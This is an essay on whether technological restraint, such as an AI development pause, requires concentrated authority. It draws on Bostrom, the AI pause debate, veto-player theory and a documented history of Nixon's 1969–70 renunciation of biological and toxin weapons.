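# Top-down executive decisions as a source of technological restraint

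## The claim that a pause needs concentrated authority

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, test, build or deploy a technology that the decider could have pursued. One form is a moratorium, a declared stop to an activity that is usually temporary and not legally binding, such as the halt to nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958. Another is a renunciation, a declared, open-ended abandonment of a whole class of technology, as when President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. In biology and artificial intelligence (AI), the usual word is "pause", meaning a temporary stop to research, training or release.

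Legislatures, scientists and regulators have all restrained technologies, but in some of the best-known cases one person at the top of a government could order a stop without first winning a vote. Those cases bear on the debate over whether to pause AI development, which has continued since a March 2023 open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Some people in that debate claim that a pause requires concentrated authority. Supporters of a pause who believe this have a reason to want power in fewer hands, while opponents who believe it can count the concentration of power as a drawback of pausing.

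### What the claim could mean

"Concentrated authority" can mean at least three things. Authority within one body means that one person can decide for a government or company without others' consent. Control of the field means that one government, company or project does most of the relevant work, so that halting its own work would nearly stop the technology. Worldwide enforcement means that an authority can make every state and company comply.

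Authority within one body, control of a field and worldwide enforcement need not go together. The dictator of a small, poor country has complete authority within one body but controls no field of technology. In 1946 the United States controlled the field of nuclear weapons because it was the only state that had them, but its president shared power over the programme with Congress. No one has ever been able to enforce limits on nuclear weapons worldwide, although treaties and pressure have helped to keep the number of nuclear states to nine.

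The claim also comes in different strengths. If concentrated authority is necessary, then no pause happens, or none lasts, without it, and one good counterexample refutes the claim. If it is sufficient, a pause follows wherever someone has the authority. Few people would explicitly defend that version, since a leader who is free to stop a programme is also free to speed it up or hide it. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) separates the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to track how much risk it involves. A leader who can restrain development but has little ability to track the risk may stop at the wrong moment or never. The weakest version holds only that concentrated authority makes a pause more likely or longer. A single counterexample cannot refute this version, so testing it requires comparing many leaders and states, including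 those that never paused anything.

### Worldwide enforcement

The most sweeping argument that a pause needs concentrated authority concerns worldwide enforcement and draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows whether the urn holds one. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

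That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. They also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. And the world contains many actors with a wide range of motives, a few of whom would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

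Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and that President Franklin Roosevelt learned of this in time and banned nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and some would guess it. An employee would let the secret slip, or a scientist abroad would discover it independently. The ban would fail even if the president had complete authority at home. Bostrom also thinks that one actor's caution may not help much where states have strong incentives to use a weapon first, and that it does basically nothing where any individual could cause the disaster. His general remedy is extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

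Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports the claim about pauses less than it may seem to. He treats its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The governance he describes is what a civilisation would need to survive whatever technologies it invents, which is much more demanding than stopping one identified technology for some years. He favours discouraging particular lines of work now, such as laser enrichment of uranium, without waiting for a world authority. Under the hypothesis, worldwide enforcement could also come from one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, rather than from a world government that states create by agreement.

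Matthew Barnett applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2023, in an online debate among people who already thought AI dangerous. He had no firm view on brief pauses. He worried about an indefinite pause that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, and he put the chance of one at between 10 and 50 per cent. He argued that it may be impossible to prove an AI system safe, so governments would tend to extend a pause they had meant to be temporary.

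Barnett argued that such a pause would get harder to maintain over time. A country that abandoned it could become enormously rich, and governments already fail to suppress tax havens, where the gain from defecting is much smaller. The cost of training a given system also falls as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, so enforcers could start by monitoring a few giant data centres but would eventually have to monitor almost everyone. He thought that after a few decades, plausibly only a global police state could enforce the pause. He concluded that campaigning for an indefinite pause is a bad idea.

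The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*, thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties fail when countries do not sign them or when they do not work, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. He added that California has in practice banned most house-building, which people a century ago might have thought would require a police state.

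Alexander's two points support different conclusions. If a long ban would collapse before anyone became a tyrant, then Barnett is right that it needs strong enforcement and wrong only about how likely anyone is to supply it. The housing example is a stronger objection to Barnett, because local objectors and regulators have held back construction for decades without central direction. Barnett's own examples raise the same difficulty. No world government enforced the temporary stops he cites as having become lasting, which include bans on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. His conclusion therefore depends on AI being different, with a far larger reward for defecting and equipment that eventually becomes far cheaper. That may well be true, but the argument concerns AI over several decades and has little bearing on a two-year pause.

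### Control of the field

An actor that controls the field does not need to enforce anything on others, at least for a while. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers stop just before their systems become dangerous and resume just before the nearest rival catches up. Their lead limits the length of the pause, so a two-year lead allows a pause of almost two years. In theory, a single leading laboratory could do this without asking anyone. But as Alexander says, the leader may not know how big its lead is or how close the danger is.

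*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers whether to deliberately concentrate authority over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It gives two reasons why merging the Western projects could make a pause easier. A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would face less pressure to skimp on safety. Pooling the West's computing power might also speed the project up and widen its lead over China, which would let it pause for longer in the crucial period between human-level and superintelligent AI.

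Other effects point the opposite way. China might pool its own efforts in response, which would leave the gap unchanged or narrow it. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the merged project and reduce the lead it was meant to gain. If a government centralised AGI development to beat China, it could also find stopping at the crucial time harder to justify at home, even with a larger lead. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising would do net harm, mainly because, with power concentrated, fewer independent actors would have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and a small group would find a coup easier. A less drastic option in the same note is to keep several projects but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

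The strongest objection to the sufficiency claim is political. A government that builds one big project because of a rivalry gains the ability to stop, but the rivalry is also its best reason to continue. Forethought offers this as a possibility and has no data for it, but Bostrom recalls a case that fits. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and they kept working after Germany's defeat.

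Control can also be concentrated among suppliers. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years on training new frontier AI models, and two of them explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train such models and would instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The plan is conceivable because a few firms hold near-monopolies over large parts of the chip supply chain. Governments would still have to decide to impose it, but this concentration would leave fewer parties to police.

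### Restraint without a commander

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already questioned these arguments' shared assumption that restraint is rare and takes rare powers. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with different cultures have often been similarly cautious, sometimes with no explicit agreement between them. Slowing AI could likewise mean that researchers decline certain work, funders move their money, laboratories agree on when to halt, or journals delay publication, none of which requires a world government. People also coordinate without treaties, through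 stigma, imitation and shared interest.

The sand example settles little by itself, because nobody gains from eating sand and somebody might gain a great deal from building AI. Grace's more serious argument uses a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. This is a standard arms race, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that, if either player builds, a disaster follows and each loses 10 units.

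- If the rival holds back, holding back gives 0 and building gives an average of −1.
- If the rival builds, holding back gives −10 and building gives an average of −6.

So each player now wants to do whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice below a 45 per cent chance of disaster, and holding back always is above 90 per cent. Between the two, both players can hold back indefinitely without enforcement, provided each expects the other to. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up. The thresholds depend on them, so the structure of the game matters more than the exact figures. Barnett's reasoning fits a world where the players think disaster unlikely and the prize large. In the middle range, a leader who visibly stops first might prompt reciprocity, in which a rival matches its restraint.

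Grace does not entirely dismiss concentrated decision-making. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown, but admits that she has little evidence for this. The guess is plausible only if those ten can decide for their companies and their companies do most of the work. Barnett also fears that a stop might never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long halt is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

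Other writers propose something firmer than norms but milder than a world police. Philippe Fauchet's *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) argues that a company or country that sets itself stricter limits falls behind, and that limits will fail unless they become a global agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the blogger josefely, also rejects a unilateral slowdown and surveys ways two rival states could check on each other. Both proposals need more parties to consent, which is nearly the opposite of concentrated authority and has a drawback that political scientists have studied closely.

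### Veto players

George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker who must agree before the status quo can change. Changing a law in Greece requires the agreement of parliament. In the United States it requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto. Tsebelis predicts that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. A proposal passes only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a player can shrink the set of proposals that could pass but cannot enlarge it.

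His example from the European Union shows the opposite. For years any member government could block legislation, because an informal agreement had made unanimity the norm. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, so a single government could no longer veto most single-market measures. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

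Counting veto players can mislead, because a player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no obstacle. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", as when a French president comes from the same camp as the parliamentary majority. Much also depends on the legal instrument. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign his opponents' ordinances, they introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, for which they did not need his signature.

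Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good; that depends on what one thinks of the status quo. For technology this has an odd consequence. Before a pause, the status quo is development, and a crowd of veto players protects it. Once a pause is in force, the pause is the status quo, and the same crowd protects that. A leader who can stop a programme by order meets few obstacles, and so does the successor who wants to restart it. Codification, the turning of a leader's decision into a statute or treaty that a successor cannot simply cancel, adds veto players on the way out. (Tsebelis's theory concerns decisions inside one political system. Between sovereign states it fits less well, because a state can often leave an agreement without the others' permission.)

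### A simplified illustration

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a proposal to pause some technology comes up once, and all *n* independent veto players must agree to start the pause or to end it. Each agrees to start it with probability 0.5 and, in any later year, to end it with probability 0.3.

With one veto player, the pause starts half the time and lasts 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, on average. With three, it starts with probability 0.5³, or one time in eight. But the chance that all three agree to end it in a given year is only 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so it lasts about 37 years on average. The expected number of pause-years is the chance of a start times the average length, which is 1.7 for one veto player and 4.6 for three. For n veto players it is (0.5/0.3)ⁿ, which grows with each one added. The same is true of other probabilities, as long as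 each veto player is more likely to agree to start a pause than to agree to end one in a given year.

If the rule is changed so that the pause lapses each year unless everyone renews it, a player who would have ended it with probability 0.3 renews it with probability 0.7. This changes nothing for a single decider. Three players all renew with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so their pause lasts a year and a half on average.

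| Rule | Chance of starting | Average length (years) | Expected pause-years | Expected pause-years within the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider starts and ends it | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Three must agree to start, and three to end | 0.125 | 37 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Three must agree to start, and three to renew each year | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One decider starts it, three must agree to end | 0.5 | 37 | 18.5 | 2.4 |

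Whether dispersed authority produces more or less restraint depends on what happens when nobody agrees and on the period that matters. The three-player pause produces more total years of restraint than the single decider only because of rare stops that last for decades, and if the danger falls within the next five years, the single decider does better. The arrangement in the last row, where one person can start the pause and several must agree to end it, does best both in total years and over the next five years. Real veto players are not independent, because they read the same news and share political parties, and three who always think alike behave like a single decider.

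### Four questions for the historical cases

A president may decide alone or after an interagency review, in which government departments set out options and argue for them. If every department already wanted the decision, it shows little about the power of one person. In AI, the decision may be a chief executive's. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that companies that profit from their products should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

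Concentrated authority within one body was necessary to a stop only if a wider body would have refused it. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer because it concerns votes that nobody held, though polls, legislators' positions and later votes on the same matter can give some indication. If the wider body would have agreed anyway, the leader's authority may have made the stop happen sooner without being necessary to it.

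If a country stopped work on a technology and its rivals followed without being compelled, worldwide enforcement was not necessary in that case. If the rivals continued, it matters how much of the field that country controlled, since a country that does most of the work can slow a technology by stopping alone.

A leader's decision to stop work on a technology may end with the leader's term, outlast it by being written into law, or survive through habit and stigma after people have forgotten the original reasons. The work may also continue in secret while the public ban remains in place.

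## Nixon gives up biological and toxin weapons, 1969–1970

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons of every kind, a decision that needed no vote in Congress. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make. The government has since declassified most of the papers behind both decisions, so historians can follow what each department wanted before he chose. The first decision followed a long review in which almost everyone agreed with him, so the toxin decision came much closer to being restraint by one person.

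### The arsenal and the accidents

The Army had worked on biological weapons since 1942. *Biological warfare*, a review by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2000), says that by the late 1960s the Army had the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia (rabbit fever). It also had the microbes that cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which would make people too ill to fight. Its two toxins were botulinum, which is lethal, and a staphylococcal poison that incapacitates. The Army loaded these agents into bomblets and spray tanks, which it kept in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Its laboratories were at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

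The weapons worked, at least in trials. In 1964 the military ran 20 night tests over the Pacific in which a bomber released a cloud of infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. Tucker concludes that Nixon ended the programme just as it had finally succeeded.

The armed services showed little interest in the result. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who first visited Fort Detrick in 1963 and became the programme's most effective critic, explains why in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. A commander can't work out how many aircraft to send without knowing what dose infects a human being. Trials on volunteers eventually established the dose for tularemia, but as far as Meselson knew, the Air Force still did not buy the weapon.

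The stocks were small too. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints minutes in which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that they came to pounds rather than tons. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) cites an inventory from July 1970 that included 220 pounds of anthrax, enough to kill a great many people but a minor part of the American arsenal.

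Most of the public anger concerned chemical weapons. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed thousands of sheep (3,000 by Tucker's count). In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American depot on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then governed by the United States, and exposed about two dozen Americans. American forces also faced criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Biological weapons drew opposition too. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) credits Meselson with encouraging more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against their development.

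Congress also added a section to the military procurement act for 1970 that limited what the government could do with lethal chemical agents and any biological agent. According to the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), the section, as amended in October 1970, restricted the agents' transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal. Britain had proposed a treaty in Geneva that would ban biological warfare separately from chemical warfare, and the US government needed to respond.

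### The review

The first push inside the government came from the Pentagon. On 30 April 1969, before the Okinawa leak and the British draft, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He recommended that the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, study chemical and biological warfare at once, because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Kissinger agreed on 9 May. On 28 May, in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), he ordered the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the arms control agency to review the threat from such weapons, their usefulness, the rules for testing and stockpiling them, and whether to join the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The United States had signed that treaty, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war,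 but had never ratified it.

Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes, and he told Kissinger that people could support biological research but not biological warfare. On 15 August, with the review still under way, he halted the production of biological agents. In a note that month, he told the assistant secretary responsible for the Pentagon's contribution to draw on every interested part of the department, but to consult him as papers on the main questions took shape. The note appears in the State Department's document catalogue, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Yet the Army Staff, the headquarters of the service that ran the programme, had almost no part in the work. The Pentagon's contribution came in late, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October.

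Over the summer the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, had separately recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pressed these findings on Kissinger on 22 October. He added that if Nixon agreed, he should publicise the decision widely, because years without a consistent policy had left the public sceptical and cynical. Kissinger's National Security Council staff made a similar complaint in their summary for the review, conceding that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" from which anyone could work out what the programmes were for.

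On 30 October Kissinger chaired a 90-minute meeting of officials below cabinet rank. According to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), only Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, wanted a full capability. He argued that the United States might sign a strict nuclear arms treaty and then face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. He also suggested that a germ that gave defenders a week of high fever could be useful in a landing on an island. Asked whether such a weapon might kill people who were already weak, he acknowledged that some would die, possibly including children and the elderly.

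Kissinger summarised the opposing case. Biological weapons were poorly suited to retaliation because it would take time to detect an attack, respond and make anyone ill, and the United States also had nuclear weapons. Ronald Spiers of the State Department thought there was a consensus for keeping only research.

None of them knew what biological weapons the Soviet Union had. Edward Proctor of the CIA said that the agency had no information on Soviet plans and that its evidence was ambiguous at best. Vannoy said that without on-site inspectors the United States could not tell whether a country was producing biological weapons, and Proctor agreed. The Joint Chiefs used this ignorance as a reason to keep the weapons. Most of the others thought it mattered little, since the United States would not need biological weapons to respond to a biological attack.

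Kissinger was dissatisfied with the options paper, which split the subject into 11 issues, and had it reworked so that biological and chemical weapons stood apart. The interagency report went to the council on 10 November. On 17 November he sent Nixon a shorter paper with four options for biological weapons:

1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons.
2. Keep incapacitating weapons only.
3. Keep only research and development, for both attack and defence.
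4. Keep only research and development for defence, and to guard against technological surprise.

He recommended the fourth, and told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported it.

The new separation of biological from chemical weapons helped the case for renunciation. While both were grouped as "chemical and biological warfare", giving up biological weapons would have cast doubt on chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued. Separating them let Nixon renounce biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

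### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened the council's meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and one they had little real knowledge of. In the minutes that Mauroni reprints, Wheeler then argued for the Joint Chiefs that the United States should keep its biological stockpile and the option of producing more. He said the programme was cheap, and that Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. He added that enemy stocks were hard to verify and that having no means of reply would be a catastrophe. Yet he also said that a biological attack on the United States would require a massive conventional or nuclear response, which left little use for the biological stockpile.

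The civilians who spoke next did not support Wheeler. Philip Farley of the arms control agency said it would welcome a limit to research and development. DuBridge doubted that the weapons were of much use for retaliation, since the effects of an attack might not appear for two weeks and the reply might take two more. Wheeler then gave way, saying that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme "pointed to defense".

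Laird, his civilian superior, then said that biological weapons had no deterrent value and that the United States should renounce them while continuing research and immunisation. He focused mostly on chemical weapons, which he thought the country was about to lose. He complained that the paper contained no plan for handling Congress and the public, and Nixon agreed that it was not a good paper.

The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), followed on 25 November. It renounced all biological warfare, including the use of incapacitating agents. It confined future work to defensive research, such as immunisation and safety measures, and required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. It also allowed research into the offensive aspects of an agent where this was necessary to develop a defence. Vannoy had argued in October that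 nobody could test a defence without offensive weapons, so this exception gave the Joint Chiefs part of what they wanted.

Nixon kept chemical weapons, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He renounced only their first use, and he exempted tear gas and herbicides even from that. He made the announcement in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, after a breakfast briefing for leaders of both parties. (Wampler places it at Fort Detrick, but the photographs that the Nixon Library's *November 25, 1969* catalogues come from the White House.)

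### Toxins, February 1970

Bacteria, snakes and shellfish produce toxins, but a toxin is not alive and cannot multiply in the body, so in use it resembles a chemical weapon. The November order did not settle whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. Officials disagreed, and the *New York Times* reported this within weeks.

On 18 December Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff described the toxin programme in a memorandum that Wampler summarises. The military had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum, a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, and very small amounts of shellfish poison and snake venom for research. The Joint Chiefs thought only the staphylococcal toxin was worth developing. Guhin and DuBridge both favoured calling toxins chemicals, which would have kept them out of the November renunciation. On 31 December Kissinger ordered another review.

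That review produced three options. Option I, which the Joint Chiefs preferred, kept the right to make and stockpile toxins by any method. Option II, Laird's choice, gave up toxins from living organisms but left open making them by chemical synthesis. Option III, which the State Department wanted, gave up all toxins except for defensive research. David Packard, Laird's deputy, acknowledged on 12 February that the United States could not yet make toxins by synthesis. Option II therefore meant destroying the existing weapons and funding research towards a replacement that might never exist.

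This time Nixon did not meet with the department heads. Kissinger's memorandum recommended Option II, but Nixon, at Key Biscayne, Florida, wrote "OPTION III" on it. Kissinger had reportedly changed his mind by then as well. The order that followed on 20 February renounced toxins whether they were produced by organisms or synthesized.

Meselson attributes the choice to Nixon's concern for his authority and credibility. He had written Kissinger a paper on toxins that mostly covered technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells, but one section was headed "The Authority and Credibility of the President". Its main point, taken from a newspaper editorial, was that a president who had just renounced germs could hardly then accept botulism. On the evening of the decision, Kissinger telephoned mutual friends to find a copy. He later told Meselson that this section was the only part of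 the paper that mattered to Nixon, and added, more coarsely, that nobody cared about toxins anyway. Meselson was 94 when he told this story, which flatters his own paper, and his account of Nixon's view is second-hand because he never met Nixon. But the story fits what the other papers show of Nixon's interests, and Laird's side had offered no military argument strong enough to outweigh the concern for credibility.

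Meselson can only guess that Kissinger first took the middle position because he did not want to fight Laird, whose support he needed on other questions. Interagency reviews tend to produce this sort of compromise between departments, and Nixon went further than the compromise.

### Why Nixon gave them up

In public, Nixon said that biological weapons were unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable and capable of causing global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false, because none of the agents in the American stockpile spread from person to person and field trials had shown that the clouds behaved fairly predictably. Tucker is too harsh on the claim of unpredictability, though the claim about global epidemics is harder to defend. The trials measured how far an infectious cloud would drift, but officials in October were also unsure how people would respond, and one of DuBridge's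 staff said that they had little data to judge the effect even on an island.

The recurring motive in the private papers is that the weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear arms. But in October Vannoy called the weapons highly effective against civilians, and another participant said that American experiments had shown they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. All the participants agreed that a country could acquire them before nuclear weapons.

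That agreement points to a second motive, which Meselson had identified on his own in 1963, after an officer at Fort Detrick told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than the atomic bomb. He thought a strategic weapon that anybody could afford was the last thing a rich nuclear power should want. Tucker finds it plausible that the renunciation was meant to persuade poorer countries that germ weapons were not worth the trouble. He calls that message misleading because the American trials had shown the opposite.

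Tucker argues that the Vietnam War gave Nixon another reason. Giving up weapons that the services hardly wanted could deflect criticism of the tear gas and herbicides they were using there every day, and protect a chemical arsenal that the Pentagon considered more important. The order supports this interpretation, since it exempts tear gas and herbicides by name. In the November meeting, Laird defended tear gas as a way to reduce casualties, and Attorney General John Mitchell wanted it for the police.

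Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. On the evening of the announcement, he telephoned H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, and asked for a staff meeting the next day. According to Haldeman's diary, which the Nixon Library reproduces, Kissinger was to explain there that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this or several other recent successes because he lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders. Nixon thought this would give the liberals on his staff something to think about.

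The weapons' low military value was probably the main reason for Nixon's decision, because it meant the United States gave up little to gain the other benefits. Public anger helps explain why he turned his attention to such an inexpensive programme ten months into his presidency.

### Would a wider body have refused?

Historians often call the renunciation "unilateral", and it was in the sense that Nixon asked nothing of the Soviet Union in return. That does not mean he overruled his generals or acted against his own government's advice. Even the Nixon Foundation, which has reason to magnify his role, says the National Security Council "overwhelmingly agreed" that the weapons were unnecessary.

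If the council had voted on 18 November, renunciation would have won easily. The outcome is harder to judge if the Joint Chiefs had held a veto. Wheeler's fallback position, a small defensive programme, was close to what Nixon ordered, but Wheeler knew that he was outnumbered and that the president could decide without him. With a veto, he might have held out or traded his consent for a larger chemical programme.

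The Army Staff had the most to lose but little say in the papers, which also weakens the evidence of consensus. Laird's concentrated authority over the Pentagon may have mattered here as much as Nixon's over the government. Laird asked for the review, and he stopped production three months before the president decided.

The evidence on what Congress would have done without Nixon is mixed. The act that restricted biological agents became law on 19 November, the day after the council met, so legislators had settled on limits before they knew what Nixon would do. But the act did not abolish the weapons, and the Senate had failed to approve the Geneva Protocol since the 1920s. Nixon resubmitted the Protocol in 1970, and it stalled again, this time because senators who objected to his exemption for tear gas and herbicides wanted more restraint than he did. In December 1974 the Senate approved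 both the Protocol and the new treaty against biological weapons without a dissenting vote. By then the American stockpile was gone, so the vote is only weak evidence of what senators would have done in 1969.

The best evidence is the November order itself, in which Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept chemical ones. He had the same powers over both, so his authority cannot explain the difference. The Pentagon wanted chemical weapons and cared much less about biological ones, and in both cases Nixon did roughly what its civilian head advised.

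Nixon's personal authority made the decision quick and thorough. The announcement came just under six months after the order for a review. A process that needed every department's agreement might have stopped at the second or third option, which would have kept incapacitating weapons or offensive research.

On toxins, the president's freedom to decide alone probably changed the result. Laird wanted Option II, Kissinger first recommended it, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to give up even less. A meeting of principals would most likely have settled on Option II, with the State Department in the minority. Nixon's decision to go further made little military difference, since the country could not yet make the synthetic toxin weapons that Option II would have allowed, but it closed a loophole. The later treaty covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, and the United States could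 hardly have supported that wording while trying to synthesise botulinum for use in war.

### The stocks, and what the CIA kept

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the biological agents, toxins and munitions. He proposed to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to transfer the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and the production plant at Pine Bluff to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. The Army destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972. Fort Detrick became a centre for cancer research.

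The CIA kept some poisons despite the president's order. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, held three days of hearings on them. The agency had found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a few milligrams of cobra venom in one of its own laboratories. Nathan Gordon, who had run the chemistry branch of the CIA's technical division, testified that he had decided to keep the toxin. He had understood the order to cover the military's biological weapons, and he regarded the toxin as a chemical that the CIA could hold. Richard Helms, who had been the director at the time, said he had told his subordinates to get rid of the agency's stocks, but nobody could produce a written instruction.

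The exhibits at the hearings included an inventory, found at a CIA building, that listed 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler counts that anthrax, smallpox and several other agents among the stocks the agency held in violation of the ban. The inventory does not prove that the agents on it still existed in 1975, so the shellfish toxin is stronger evidence of a violation.

Nixon's order of February 1970 had expressly covered toxins from both sources, so Gordon had misinterpreted it. Officials can make this kind of mistake when an order reaches them through several layers of an organisation that works in secret. Although the CIA had no veto over the renunciation, one of its middle managers kept part of it from being carried out for five years.

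The clause on defensive research left more in doubt. In July 1970 Guhin told Kissinger that the government had no clear understanding of whether the new policy required any secret biological research. He recommended that the annual review of the programmes include anything classified. In September 2001 the *New York Times* described secret projects under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, including a plan to engineer a potentially deadlier anthrax, which some officials feared might violate the treaty.

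### The 1972 Convention and its missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention turned Nixon's decision into a treaty obligation. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 it accepted Britain's proposal to treat them separately, and that August the two superpowers submitted matching drafts. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose.

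The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Three of the permanent members at the time, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had written the drafts that shaped the treaty.

*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines the renunciation's unintended consequences, which may include a weak treaty. The reasoning is that a country that has already given up its weapons has nothing left to trade for inspections. It also has less reason to insist on them, since its own disarmament no longer depends on what inspectors find. Officials anticipated the second effect. In October 1969, William Cargo of the State Department said verification would be a less acute issue if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard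 Pedersen agreed, and said that after a unilateral limitation they could argue for the treaty on the basis of what they would get out of it.

Officials also considered the loss of bargaining power, but in relation to chemical weapons. Kissinger's paper of 17 November reported an argument that eliminating those weapons unilaterally would give up a valuable bargaining counter. It listed no such argument for biological weapons.

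The bargaining counter may not have been worth much. Britain's draft, written before Nixon's decision, provided for investigations of complaints under UN auspices but not for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspection of its military sites in every arms negotiation of the period. The Americans were not eager for foreign inspectors at home either. When Kissinger asked whether an obtrusive inspection would bother the United States, Spiers replied that there would be complications. A few hundred pounds of agents that the Air Force did not want were unlikely to change any of this. Renouncing the weapons first probably made American negotiators less insistent on verification, but they could not have obtained better verification in 1971.

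Later governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Meselson joined the American delegation at one of the negotiations in Geneva over a verification protocol. He blames their failure on a trade association of drug companies, which he says never consulted its members. The head of Merck told him that Merck would welcome inspections of its factories, since the public could already visit them. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol because it doubted that the measures could detect cheating and feared they would put confidential business information and defensive research at risk.

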